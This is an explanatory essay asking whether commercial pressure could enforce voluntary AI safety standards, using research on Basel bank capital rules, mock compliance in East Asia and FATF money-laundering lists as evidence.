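# Could markets enforce voluntary AI safety standards? Lessons from banking's Basel rules

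## What is market discipline, and which AI safety standards could it enforce?

Market discipline is pressure on a firm from parties that deal with it by choice. Without any legal authority, a lender can ask for more interest, a customer can buy less, and an insurer can decline to renew. Economists have studied the idea most closely in banking, where it is also formally part of the rules. The Basel standards, international rules on bank capital, liquidity and disclosure, are not legally binding on any country. Most countries with international banks adopted them anyway, and one explanation is that rating agencies, trading partners and lenders penalised the countries and banks that did not.

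Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and AI developers have drawn up several voluntary AI safety standards. These have the same legal weakness, because a developer that ignores one often breaks no law. Whether commercial pressure could make up for that weakness depends on how such pressure works and on whether the standards contain anything specific enough for a buyer or an insurer to act on.

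### Price, volume and refusal to deal

Markets can raise the cost of a risky firm's funding or restrict its volume, according to *Three observations on market discipline* (2003), a speech by Knight, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Suppose a bank borrows 100 million at 5%, and its lenders come to think it riskier. Through the price channel, they ask for 6%, so the bank pays an extra million a year and its managers have a reason to reduce the risk. Through the volume channel, they keep the rate at 5% but lend only 60 million, so the bank has to find 40 million elsewhere or shrink.

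Refusal to deal means that people stop doing business with a firm entirely. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, give the example of Penn Central, an American railway company that funded itself partly with commercial paper (short-term IOUs that a firm repays by selling new ones). When investors stopped buying the new IOUs, the company had to file for bankruptcy. Often the threat of refusal is enough. *Market Discipline*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), describes depositors and creditors influencing a bank by threatening to withdraw their money.

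All of this also applies to AI companies, where customers and insurers can exert discipline alongside lenders. But only a counterparty, meaning someone with a contract with the firm, can charge it more or cancel an order. This excludes third parties, meaning people without a contract whom the firm's conduct can harm.

### Noticing risk and changing conduct

Market discipline requires two things, which Bliss and Flannery call monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into the prices of its shares and bonds. Influence means that managers respond to a price change by fixing whatever caused it. Bliss and Flannery complained that the banking literature often conflated the two. When they wrote, there was already extensive evidence for monitoring but very little for influence, so they looked for evidence of influence.

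They matched the share and bond returns of 107 American bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) with quarterly accounts from 1986 to early 1998, which gave 2,490 observations. They then tested whether managers changed their behaviour after the price of their company's shares or bonds fell. They tried several measures of the market's signal, many possible responses by managers, and various delays between the two. The evidence of influence was weak and at best mixed, and they found no sign that managers consistently responded to quarterly price changes.

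This result is less damning than it sounds, because Bliss and Flannery were testing whether investors routinely influence managers. They accept that investors can force a firm to act in a crisis, as Penn Central's did. They also note that bank supervisors may step in before investors do, which would hide the investors' effect. Successful threats are also hard to detect, since a manager who avoids a risk for fear of the market never causes the price fall that a study could measure. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) is more favourable, reporting that bank managers do adjust key strategic variables after a warning from the stock market. Influence still needs proving, however. If an AI developer's share price falls after a safety incident, that is evidence that investors are monitoring the developer, but not that it will test its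 next model any differently.

Investors can push a company towards risk as well as away from it, depending on which of them influence its managers. Bondholders mainly want to avoid default, while shareholders may welcome a riskier strategy if the expected return is high enough. Bliss and Flannery found that a bank's share and bond prices frequently moved in opposite directions.

### The Basel standards

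The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt shook international markets. According to its own history, the committee now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. It issued its first capital standard, Basel I, in 1988 because members feared that big international banks were running down their capital and that banks in countries with lenient rules had an unfair advantage.

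Capital is, roughly, the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel I required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank holds 60 of company loans, 80 of home mortgages and 50 of government bonds. Basel I counted company loans in full, mortgages at half their value and the bonds of rich-country governments at zero, so the risk-weighted total is 60 + 40 + 0 = 100. With capital of 8, the ratio is 8%, and the bank just passes. If it then loses 2 on its company loans, capital falls to 6, risk-weighted assets to 98, and the ratio to about 6.1%. To pass again, the bank must raise about 1.8 of new capital or shrink its risk-weighted assets to 75.

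Basel II, published in 2004, made the risk weights more sensitive to risk and added two "pillars" to the minimum ratio, review by supervisors and public disclosure. Basel III came in 2010, after the financial crisis had shown how little capital and cash many banks held. It required better-quality capital, mostly common equity, and added buffers on top of the minimum. It also required banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. A leverage ratio now compares capital with all of a bank's assets, whatever their risk weight. For the bank above, the leverage ratio before its loss is 8/190, or 4.2%.

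The Basel Committee added the leverage ratio partly because the risk-weighted ratio had lost credibility. Basel II let some banks calculate their own risk weights with internal models, and by the height of the financial crisis many people no longer believed the ratios that banks reported. The Committee's own analysis found worrying variation in banks' calculations. Reforms in 2017 limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own model. AI developers have freedom comparable to that of banks under Basel II, because they run many of the safety tests on their own models.

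At the international level, the Basel standards are soft law, meaning agreed rules that carry no legal obligation. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to writing the standards into their domestic rules by an agreed date, and they review one another's work, but some miss the date. By the Committee's count, the revised credit-risk rules due in January 2023 were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025.

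The Basel rules are not legally binding in themselves, but once a country writes them into law, its banks must meet the 8% minimum capital requirement, and a supervisor enforces it. Most AI safety standards are not written into law this way, so a market that enforced them would be doing a job that in banking falls largely to the state.

### Disclosure so that markets can judge

Basel II names market discipline as its third pillar. It requires banks to publish information about their risks, because lenders and investors can't penalise a risk they can't see. Under the Basel Committee's current *Disclosure requirements*, internationally active banks must report their capital, risk-weighted assets, leverage and liquidity in a standard template, at the same time as their financial results. Where the Committee has fixed a template's format, a bank may drop a row that does not apply to it but may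 not renumber the rest, so that analysts can compare banks. A senior officer must attest in writing that the bank prepared the figures under controls its board approved. The figures need not be audited, according to the BIS summary *Pillar 3 framework*.

The Basel Committee relied on regulators to support market discipline. Its consultation paper *Pillar 3 (Market Discipline)* (2001) presented disclosure as a complement to capital requirements and supervision. The Committee conceded that a fully insured depositor "has nothing at risk" and so has no motive to discipline a bank. It also wanted supervisors to respond when a bank failed to disclose, with measures ranging from raising the matter privately to imposing fines. A bank that wanted to use its internal ratings to set its capital would have to publish how they worked or lose permission to use them.

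### The AI standards on offer

Five standards or families of standards make up most of what a market could try to enforce against frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an account of how it is meeting several of them, last updated in July 2026. In the table, "safety framework" means a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies if it finds them.

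| Standard | Date | Who it applies to | International? | What an outsider could test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024, AI Seoul Summit | 16 companies at launch; others joined later | Yes | Whether a company has published a safety framework | Voluntary; Anthropic still reports against them |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models | No, though it reaches foreign developers | Whether a signatory keeps its documents and files its reports, many of which go only to regulators | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU AI Act |
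| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | February 2025, for a code of conduct of October 2023 | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Yes | Whether an organisation has filed a report; there is no pass mark | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Yes | Whether an auditor has certified the organisation's management system | Voluntary; Anthropic holds a certificate |
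| Developers' own safety frameworks | From September 2023, when Anthropic published its first | The company that wrote the framework | No | Whether the company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it described | Voluntary in part; some now double as legal compliance documents |

No standard in the table sets one minimum for every company, as the 8% ratio does for banks. The Seoul commitments come closest in ambition, since the companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to hold back a model if they could not bring the risk below it. But each company defines its own level, as if every bank chose its own minimum ratio, so two developers can honour the commitments in full while accepting quite different risks.

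ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest for a purchasing department to use, because an auditor either grants the certificate or doesn't. The auditor examines how the organisation manages AI, including its policies, allocation of responsibilities and process for assessing risk. A company could hold the certificate and still release a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Under the G7 framework, organisations describe their practices. These descriptions are useful to readers who know the field, but other readers have to judge them without that knowledge.

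The developers' own frameworks can be much more specific. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties required safeguards to thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. An outsider with enough access could check much of that. But Anthropic writes the policy and can rewrite it, as it did in February 2026. A customer whose contract required compliance with "the policy" would then have been promised something different. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI. That framework describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and as going beyond the law in places. Where the two overlap, the state can enforce the rule, so market pressure matters most for the commitments that appear only in the voluntary policy.

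So the international standards mostly require a company to have a process or a document, while the more demanding requirements are in a regional code and private policies. The gap between them may be narrower than the list suggests, since Anthropic reports considerable overlap among the voluntary frameworks' requirements, though this is one company's reading of its own obligations.

### The proposal to govern AI through markets

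*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) makes the fullest case for using commercial pressure. It starts from the observation that companies already treat AI risk as a business risk and hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure that risk. Measuring and pricing it would therefore help sales as well as safety. The paper describes four mechanisms. Insurers would charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Auditors would check developers' claims (assurance). Large buyers would write safety requirements into their procurement standards, and investors would examine a developer's practices before investing (due diligence).

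A short formula for the value of an AI investment ties these together:

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary, and $\lambda$ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Say a company expects 10 from an AI contract, with a standard deviation of 6 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. The contract is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 to the company. If reliable disclosure by the developer cut the standard deviation to 2, the contract would be worth 9. The developer could then charge up to 2 more, and market discipline relies on this incentive to disclose.

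The formula also exposes two weak points, and Tomei and colleagues are fairly frank about both. $E(X)$ counts private returns, so harm to third parties drops out unless something, a lawsuit for instance, puts the cost back on the firm. And $\lambda$ itself changes with how much investors know. They model it as

$$\lambda(I) = \lambda_0 \cdot e^{s I}$$

where $I$ is the gap between what the developer knows and what the market knows, and $s$ is the market's sensitivity to that gap. If $s$ is positive, ignorance makes investors cautious and a secretive developer pays for its secrecy. If $s$ is negative, ignorance makes them bold, and the secretive developer gets its money on better terms than it should. Tomei and colleagues plot both cases without estimating which one holds for AI. They do remark that $\lambda$ is low during AI hype cycles, which is hardly encouraging.

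Their evidence comes from other industries, and some of it shows market discipline acting only after harm was done. Investors pressed BP to disclose more and change its strategy after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, and Zoom brought in outside security firms after its weaknesses had become a public embarrassment. Their best example is commercial property, where rising insurance premiums influenced owners, in Bliss and Flannery's sense, to fit new roofs before the next storm. But insurers have decades of storm claims and nothing comparable for frontier AI.

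All four mechanisms need information, so Tomei and colleagues' central recommendation is standardised disclosure. Developers would report, for example, where their training data came from, the results of adversarial testing, and how much computing power they used each quarter for training, safety work and running their models. Common measures would make it harder for developers to appear safe without being safe, which Tomei and colleagues call "safety washing" and compare with greenwashing among funds that market themselves as ethical. They recommend lighter requirements for small firms, citing an estimate that a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. They do not claim that markets could protect society alone, and they want the four mechanisms to work alongside regulation.

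In Basel's terms, this is Pillar 3 (disclosure) without Pillar 1 (minimum capital requirements). A buyer could learn that one developer uses 4% of its computing power for safety work and another uses 9%, but would have no agreed minimum to judge them against. Each buyer and insurer would have to set its own, and a developer that failed one buyer's test could sell to another.

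## Did markets penalise banks and countries that ignored Basel standards?

Markets could have enforced the Basel standards in two ways. Lenders and depositors could have charged weak banks more or taken their money elsewhere, and investors could have avoided countries whose governments hadn't adopted the rules. Good evidence shows that lenders and depositors notice weak banks. The evidence on countries is thinner, and much of it concerns foreign bank supervisors rather than investors. Those supervisors could keep a bank out of their markets.

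### Risky banks and their funding costs

Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, tested whether riskier American banks paid more to borrow. They studied subordinated debentures, bonds that are repaid only after depositors and other creditors if the bank fails, so their holders have a strong reason to watch the bank's health. They compared the extra yield on these bonds over government bonds from 1983 to 1991 with signs of risk in the banks' accounts, such as bad loans and heavy borrowing. The two were barely related in the early years, but by the end of the period riskier banks were paying more.

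Government policy probably explains the change. In 1984 regulators rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, and protected both its depositors and its bondholders, so investors could reasonably expect the same treatment at other big banks. Later in the decade regulators let some bondholders take losses, and investors began to price the risk.

Depositors can also put pressure on banks. In *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001) tracked individual banks in Argentina, Chile and Mexico through the 1980s and 1990s. When a bank's condition got worse, its deposits fell and the interest rates it paid depositors rose. Deposit insurance did not seem to weaken this reaction, perhaps because depositors doubted that the insurer would pay in full and on time. Depositors also became more sensitive to risk after a banking crisis.

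It is less clear whether banks then changed course. Bliss and Flannery found little sign that American bank managers responded to movements in their banks' share and bond prices. Withdrawals by depositors are harder to ignore, because the bank has to replace the money or shrink. But it can replace the money by offering higher interest, then make riskier loans to cover the cost, so a bank that responds to market discipline may not become safer.

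These studies test whether creditors react to risk, not whether they react when a bank or country ignores a standard. Creditors want their money back, so a Basel ratio matters to them only if it helps them judge whether they will get it.

### Why countries adopted Basel I

By 2005 more than 120 countries were applying Basel I, according to a count cited in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017). Most of them had no part in writing it. *Compliance with International Soft Law* (Ho, 2002) used a dataset of 107 countries to test which economic and political features were associated with adoption. Market forces "partially explain" the decisions to adopt, which Ho takes as support for the view that countries follow non-binding rules to protect their reputation.

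Ho's results also suggest that domestic politics played a large role. Democracies were more likely to adopt the standards, one of the study's most robust findings, and there was some evidence that corruption and divided government were associated with less adoption. If countries adopted mainly out of fear of investors, it is hard to see why democracies would have done so more readily than autocracies that borrow from the same lenders. Countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to adopt, which is also hard to explain by market pressure, since a country coming out of a crisis has the most need to win lenders back.

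Foreign supervisors had a more direct way to make non-adoption costly. Jones and Zeitz explain that, under the Basel framework, supervisors should check whether a foreign bank's home regulation is adequate, meaning in line with Basel and other international standards. For example, if a Korean bank wants to open in London and British supervisors judge Korean regulation inadequate, they can make the bank set up a subsidiary, which is a separate local company, instead of a branch. A subsidiary costs more to run because a group with branches can raise money wherever it is cheapest and lend it wherever it earns most.

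Jones and Zeitz cite later work by the political scientist Hyoung-kyu Chey that identifies access to foreign markets as a major driver of Basel I adoption in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1990s. This pressure came from public authorities deciding who could do business in their territory, so it wasn't market discipline, even though Korean and Taiwanese banks would certainly have felt it as commercial pressure.

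An earlier doctoral thesis, *Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey, 2006), examined whether adopting the Basel standards changed anything in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan between 1988 and 2003. All three countries formally complied for most of those years. Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout, meaning that the authorities helped banks satisfy the wording of the rules while escaping their purpose. Korea and Taiwan also complied cosmetically for much of the period. Chey found a high degree of real compliance only in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in Korea from the late 1990s.

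Market pressure helped produce formal compliance in Chey's three countries, but it did not secure real compliance, which required domestic enforcement. That enforcement depended on the regulator's independence, who would bear the cost, and whether the authorities could cope if banks openly failed to meet the standard.

### How much of Basel II did other countries adopt?

Basel II gave countries more to choose from. Jones and Zeitz split it into ten components and used surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, a training and research body for supervisors, to count how many each country outside the Basel Committee had adopted. By 2015, 71 of 100 jurisdictions had adopted at least one component, 19 had only drafted rules, and 10 had done neither. The average was 3.52 components. For Basel III, which was newer, 41 had adopted at least one of eight components, and the average was 1.34. The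 surveys were voluntary and regulators reported on themselves, so the true figures may be lower.

Jones and Zeitz call this adoption "shallow and highly selective", which may be a little harsh for Basel II. Eight of the ten components are alternative ways of measuring three types of risk. A country that picked one simple method for each type, and also adopted the rules on supervision and disclosure, would have a complete but basic version of Basel II and score only five. Excluding the 29 jurisdictions that scored zero, the average is also about five. But 18 of the 71 adopters had only one or two components, and only 39 had adopted something from all three pillars.

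Jones and Zeitz ran simple regressions to find out which countries adopted more of the standards, using 2008 data for Basel II and 2015 data for Basel III. The most reliable predictor was the size of the financial sector, measured by credit to the private sector as a share of GDP. Countries where this share was about 39 percentage points higher tended to have adopted roughly two more components of Basel II. Countries with at least one domestic bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II than those without, and 0.76 more of Basel III. Countries with better regulation in general also tended to adopt more of Basel II, as did those with bigger stock markets.

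The result for banks operating abroad is consistent with foreign supervisors guarding their markets, since a country whose banks operate only at home has little to fear from those supervisors. It is also consistent with concern about reputation. An executive director of India's central bank said that a perception of weaker regulation would put Indian banks at a disadvantage in global competition. The regressions cannot separate these two motives. Jones and Zeitz had few countries and patchy data, so they tested most factors one at a time, in most cases controlling only for the size of the financial sector. They offer the results as support for their explanations rather than proof.

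Some countries adopted little of Basel because they lacked the capacity to do more. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600, and supervisors in developing countries named a shortage of skilled staff as their biggest obstacle. Lenders can charge a country more for staying out, but that doesn't give it the bank examiners it needs. Countries that stay out aren't necessarily lax, either. More than a third of national regulators in Africa required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III did, so a sensible investor would have had no reason to penalise them for departing from the standards.

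### Adoption on paper

Governments under pressure from investors can also adopt a standard on paper without changing practice, which is known as mock compliance. Walter (2004), in *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, argues that they tend to do this when real compliance is expensive for domestic firms and hard for outsiders to check. He tested the idea in East Asia after the 1997–98 financial crisis.

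Bank capital meets both conditions. About 90% of the countries in a World Bank survey reported adopting the 8% minimum, and official capital ratios in the crisis countries were often higher than in the United States. Walter compared those ratios with the credit rating agency Moody's ratings of banks' own financial strength, which run from A to E and exclude the chance of a government rescue.

| Banking system | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's financial strength rating, March 2003 |
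|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D− |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
| South Korea | 10.8% | D− |
| Japan | 10.5% | D− |

Indonesian banks had the second-highest ratio and the worst rating. Walter's best example of how a high ratio could coincide with a poor rating is DBS Thai Danu Bank, the Thai subsidiary of a Singaporean group. The parent had to note in its accounts how the subsidiary would look under Singapore's rules for classifying loans. The subsidiary's bad loans would have been about five times higher, and it would have been technically insolvent, though it was solvent by Thai standards.

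In Japan, more than half the core capital of the major banks consisted of deferred tax assets, mostly past losses that a bank could set against future tax. These assets have value only if the bank makes profits again, so they do little to absorb a large loss. American rules let banks count far less of them as capital. The Japanese regulators' restraint is understandable, because applying the American limit would probably have meant recapitalising, nationalising or closing most of the country's important banks, according to an analysis by the rating agency Fitch that Walter cites.

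Moody's evidently wasn't misled by the official ratios, but governments may have had other reasons to bother with them. Openly rejecting the standard might have looked worse than adopting it badly, or the ratios might have satisfied foreign supervisors and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), even if they didn't satisfy investors. Walter doubts that reforms bring the promised benefits, such as cheaper borrowing, if investors don't believe in them. If he is right, mock compliance does little for a government in the bond market, but it may still benefit the government elsewhere.

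Walter also compared two other standards. By the end of 2003, eight of ten major East Asian economies met the IMF's standard for publishing economic data, which costs companies little, and the IMF announces whether each country meets it. None had fully adopted international accounting standards or the American equivalent, which cost companies more and are much harder to check. Singapore and Hong Kong went well beyond Basel and set their minimum capital ratio at 12%, which they could afford because their banks had come through the crisis in better shape.

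### The United States and the European Union

The most important cases of non-compliance were in the two places with the most influence over the rules. American regulators, led by the Federal Reserve, had been the main promoters of Basel II, yet in practice the United States did not implement it before the financial crisis (Quaglia 2019, *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*).

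The regulators had planned to apply Basel II to about a dozen large banks and leave some 7,000 others on Basel I. A study of its likely effects then suggested that required capital at the large banks would fall by about 15% on average, and by more than 26% at half of them. Small banks complained that their big competitors would get an unfair advantage, and many members of Congress took their side. The final rules came out in December 2007, after the agreed deadline. They temporarily limited how far required capital could fall and kept the leverage ratio, which Basel II did not contain.

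In this case the United States departed from the standard by being more cautious, so investors worried about safety had little reason to object. The complaints came from Citigroup, JPMorgan and two other large banks, which said the stricter American version would help their foreign competitors.

European legislators, by contrast, loosened Basel III when they wrote it into law in 2013. They let banks count some forms of capital that Basel III excluded, and lowered the risk weights on loans to small businesses. A British Treasury minister said at the time, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement". In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" and the United States "largely compliant". It had graded every other jurisdiction it had reviewed by then "compliant".

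Quaglia explains both cases by domestic politics. Large international banks have good access to the regulators who negotiate the standards abroad. Legislators and smaller banks get involved later, when the standards have to become law, and they change what they don't like. In Europe, business associations also got involved because they feared companies would find it harder to borrow.

The EU's rules also made it harder for investors to punish individual banks. In the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014), Nicolas Véron of the think tank Bruegel pointed out that European banks reported higher capital ratios than they would have under Basel III, and that investors couldn't tell how much higher. Even the ratios that the press called "fully-loaded Basel III" were calculated under the EU's own rules. Véron thought that this undermined trust in European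 banks and weakened the EU's influence in the Basel Committee, but he did not estimate any effect on the banks' borrowing costs.

Investors and foreign supervisors would have found it difficult to punish the EU or the United States in any case. Of the 30 banks that regulators then classed as important to the global financial system, 14 had their headquarters in the EU and 8 in the United States, so an investor who wanted to avoid both would have had only 8 left. A country that shut out American and European banks would have lost much of its access to international finance. Korean and Taiwanese banks were not important enough in the 1990s to give their countries the same protection.

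### Delays up to 2026

Even members of the Basel Committee have been slow to implement the last set of Basel III reforms, which was due in January 2023. By the Committee's count, the revised rules on market risk, which cover losses from trading, were in effect in nearly 40% of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025.

US regulators have twice proposed rules to implement the final Basel III standards. Critics said the first proposal, in July 2023, went beyond what the Basel Committee had asked for. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law-firm note, the replacement issued in March 2026 would reduce capital requirements by 2.4% for the largest banks. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) gives a reduction of up to 4.8%. The Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules in late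 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

Other countries have been waiting to see what the Americans do. Britain published its rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027, two years later than it first planned. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a conference panel of officials and bankers, says that British banks can keep their existing models for market risk until 2028, in case Britain wants to align with the American rules. The EU has postponed its market-risk rules twice.

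At the same conference, an industry speaker said that banks in countries that apply the rules strictly or on time are at a disadvantage against banks elsewhere. Bankers have an obvious interest in saying so, and one regulator on the panel said the claim that EU requirements are tougher than American ones is contested. Still, if markets reliably punished countries for being late, banks would probably urge their governments to hurry, but many banks in Europe are asking for delay.

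### How much of the claim survives?

Creditors do penalise individual banks for risk, at least when they expect to bear the losses. For countries, market pressure seems to have been one reason among several for adopting Basel standards on paper. This evidence doesn't show how strong a reason it was, because the studies by Ho and by Jones and Zeitz measured which countries adopted the standards, not how much markets penalised the others. Measuring the penalty would require comparing ratings or borrowing costs for similar banks in countries that did and didn't adopt the standards. Walter's table is the closest evidence here, and it suggests that Moody's judged the banks rather than the rules their governments had signed up to. Jones and Zeitz also remark, drawing on Walter's later work, that Basel II helped Chinese state banks improve their credit ratings, but they give no figure.

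The clearest cases of outside pressure on countries are Korea and Taiwan, where the threat came from supervisors who controlled entry to foreign markets. The IMF and the World Bank also pushed countries towards the standards. Investors therefore cannot be credited with all of the adoption after 1988. This matters for AI because a customer or an insurer can refuse to deal with a developer but cannot close a country's market to it.

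## What conditions must hold before markets punish non-compliance?

Investors may have ignored a country's record on international standards because they didn't know about it. Finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international bodies set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 to help prevent another crisis like the one in Asia. The Forum's *Issues Paper of the Task Force on Implementation of Standards* (2000) listed 12 standards as especially important for a sound financial system, on subjects such as accounting, insolvency, money laundering and the publication of economic data. For banking, the list included the Basel Committee's Core Principles, which describe how a competent supervisor works, but not the 8% capital ratio. The Forum hoped that lenders would reward countries with better credit ratings and cheaper loans for observing the standards.

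Later that year, the Financial Stability Forum's *Report of the Follow-Up Group on Incentives to Foster Implementation of Standards* (2000) set out four conditions for markets to punish non-compliance. Lenders and investors must know the standard, think it relevant to the risk they are taking, have credible and timely information about who observes it, and act on that information when they set a price or decide where to put their money. If any condition fails, there is no penalty. For example, a company buying an AI system might know ISO/IEC 42001, care about it and be able to check a developer's certificate, but still buy from an uncertified rival whose model is better.

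### What investors knew and used

To see whether the conditions held, the Forum's working group consulted more than 100 banks, fund managers, insurers and rating agencies in eleven jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Argentina. Some answered questionnaires, and others sent people to focus groups. The organisers chose focus group participants who already knew something about standards.

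Even so, most respondents had heard of only some of the 12 standards, and few knew many of them well. Few explicitly considered whether a country observed the standards before lending or investing there. Many did consider the same subjects, such as the quality of a country's bank supervision, but without checking them against the official standards.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. Many investors thought that a country's courts and politics mattered more, since good accounts are little help to a lender who can't enforce a contract or whose assets the government might seize. Some dealt only with banks so large that they expected the government to rescue them. Some pension funds and insurers followed a stock-market index, so a country's share of their money depended on the size of its companies. One bank did consider International Accounting Standards very important, but said it would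 lose 25% of its business in emerging economies if it insisted on them, so it instead looked for the soundest borrowers and structured its loans to limit the risk.

Investors found the IMF's standard for publishing economic data, the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS), especially useful, partly because it gave a yes or no answer. An analyst comparing dozens of countries can use that without reading a report on each. The IMF and the World Bank had also begun to publish written assessments of how well countries observed the standards, but most respondents were unfamiliar with them and hardly any had used them. Investors relied mainly on rating agencies, industry groups, their own local staff, and general official statistics and reports. Several complained that the assessments were too long, and others that they couldn't feed prose into their risk models. Many wanted a score from 1 to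 10, which would also give a country credit for improving before it fully complied.

The Financial Stability Forum refused to recommend scores because it thought judging and pricing risk was the private sector's job. This is a reasonable principle, but it left investors with information that many of them weren't going to use. A yes or no answer also has a weakness. One respondent to a later survey pointed out that a country could sign up to the SDDS without anyone checking the quality of its data.

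### The follow-up in 2001

The Financial Stability Forum spent the next year on seminars and publications, including about ten thousand copies of a booklet and a pamphlet. It then repeated the survey and published the results in its *Final Report of the Follow-Up Group on Incentives to Foster Implementation* (2001). Of the 51 institutions that took part again, 38 had become more aware of the standards, but only 18 found them more useful for assessing risk, and only 7 were making more use of the IMF and World Bank assessments. Institutions in New York were well ahead of those elsewhere.

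The survey also covered 20 institutions that had not taken part before. Eleven said they took compliance into account, although only three knew more than five of the 12 standards. Investors may therefore overstate how much they care about standards.

Information was still incomplete. By the end of July 2001, the IMF and the World Bank had completed 158 assessments in more than 55 countries but published only 98, because each country could decide whether to release its own. Respondents who had taken part before said they would think less of a country that kept its assessment secret, but this could penalize the country only if they knew the assessment existed.

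The Forum cited a preliminary study by the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry association, which suggested that SDDS subscribers might borrow at rates 2 to 3 percentage points lower than other countries. But the countries that subscribed were probably better run, so they might have borrowed at lower rates anyway. Argentina, which was among the first countries to mention its SDDS status in bond prospectuses filed in New York, defaulted in December 2001. Investors could tell from its subscription that it had promised to publish data, but not whether it could repay its debts.

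Bank supervisors used the standards more than investors did. The Financial Stability Forum found that nearly all the authorities it surveyed used the Basel Core Principles as a yardstick when deciding whether to license a foreign bank. This fits Chey's finding that the threat of being shut out of foreign markets pushed Korea and Taiwan towards Basel I.

### Money-laundering lists as a test

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, offers a better test of market pressure. It publishes the names of countries with weak controls. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix the problems under increased monitoring, and its "black list" is for the most serious cases. Grey-listing does not formally restrict transactions, so any loss of business depends on how banks respond.

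The FATF's lists meet most of the Forum's conditions unusually well. They are simple and public, and banks have good reason to care about them because handling dirty money can get a bank into trouble with its regulator. But this regulatory pressure makes the lists an imperfect test of market discipline. Twenty-six FATF members had issued advisories by 2001 asking their banks to take care with customers in listed countries, so banks that pull back from a listed country may be doing so to satisfy their own governments. A voluntary AI safety standard without a regulator behind it would probably get a weaker response.

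The political scientist Julia Morse argued in 2019 that banks shift business away from listed countries, whose governments then reform to stop the losses. She used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt securities. Her results imply that listing reduced these liabilities by about 14%. In later work, she described how business groups in the Philippines and Thailand pressed for reform because they feared the lists.

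Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis and got a different result. Her model controlled for economic conditions such as inflation and debt, and dropped any observation missing one of those figures. This cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls but kept the smaller sample, the effect hardly changed. They then restored the missing countries, and the effect shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from zero. So the original result seems to have depended on which countries had complete data. But the larger test had no economic controls, and Case-Ruchala and Nance warn against reading it as causal.

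By 2024 Case-Ruchala and Nance had extended the data to 2020 and looked at four kinds of financial flow: cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid. They also changed their method to compare each group of newly listed countries with countries that FATF had never listed. When countries join a list at different times, standard models can mislead because they may compare a newly listed country with one that has been listed for years. Case-Ruchala and Nance found no statistically significant effect of listing on any of the four flows.

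However, these later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a penalty. Few countries joined the list at any one time, so the groups were small. For quarterly bank liabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which includes Morse's 14%.

Case-Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people who help banks vet their customers, and these interviews suggest why a listing might matter less than governments think. Banks screen customers against many lists, which often disagree. They also buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist companies. A bank that can look up who owns a particular firm learns little more from a warning about the whole country. Rating agencies similarly told the Financial Stability Forum in 2000 that direct access to officials gave them a better picture than knowing whether a country met a standard.

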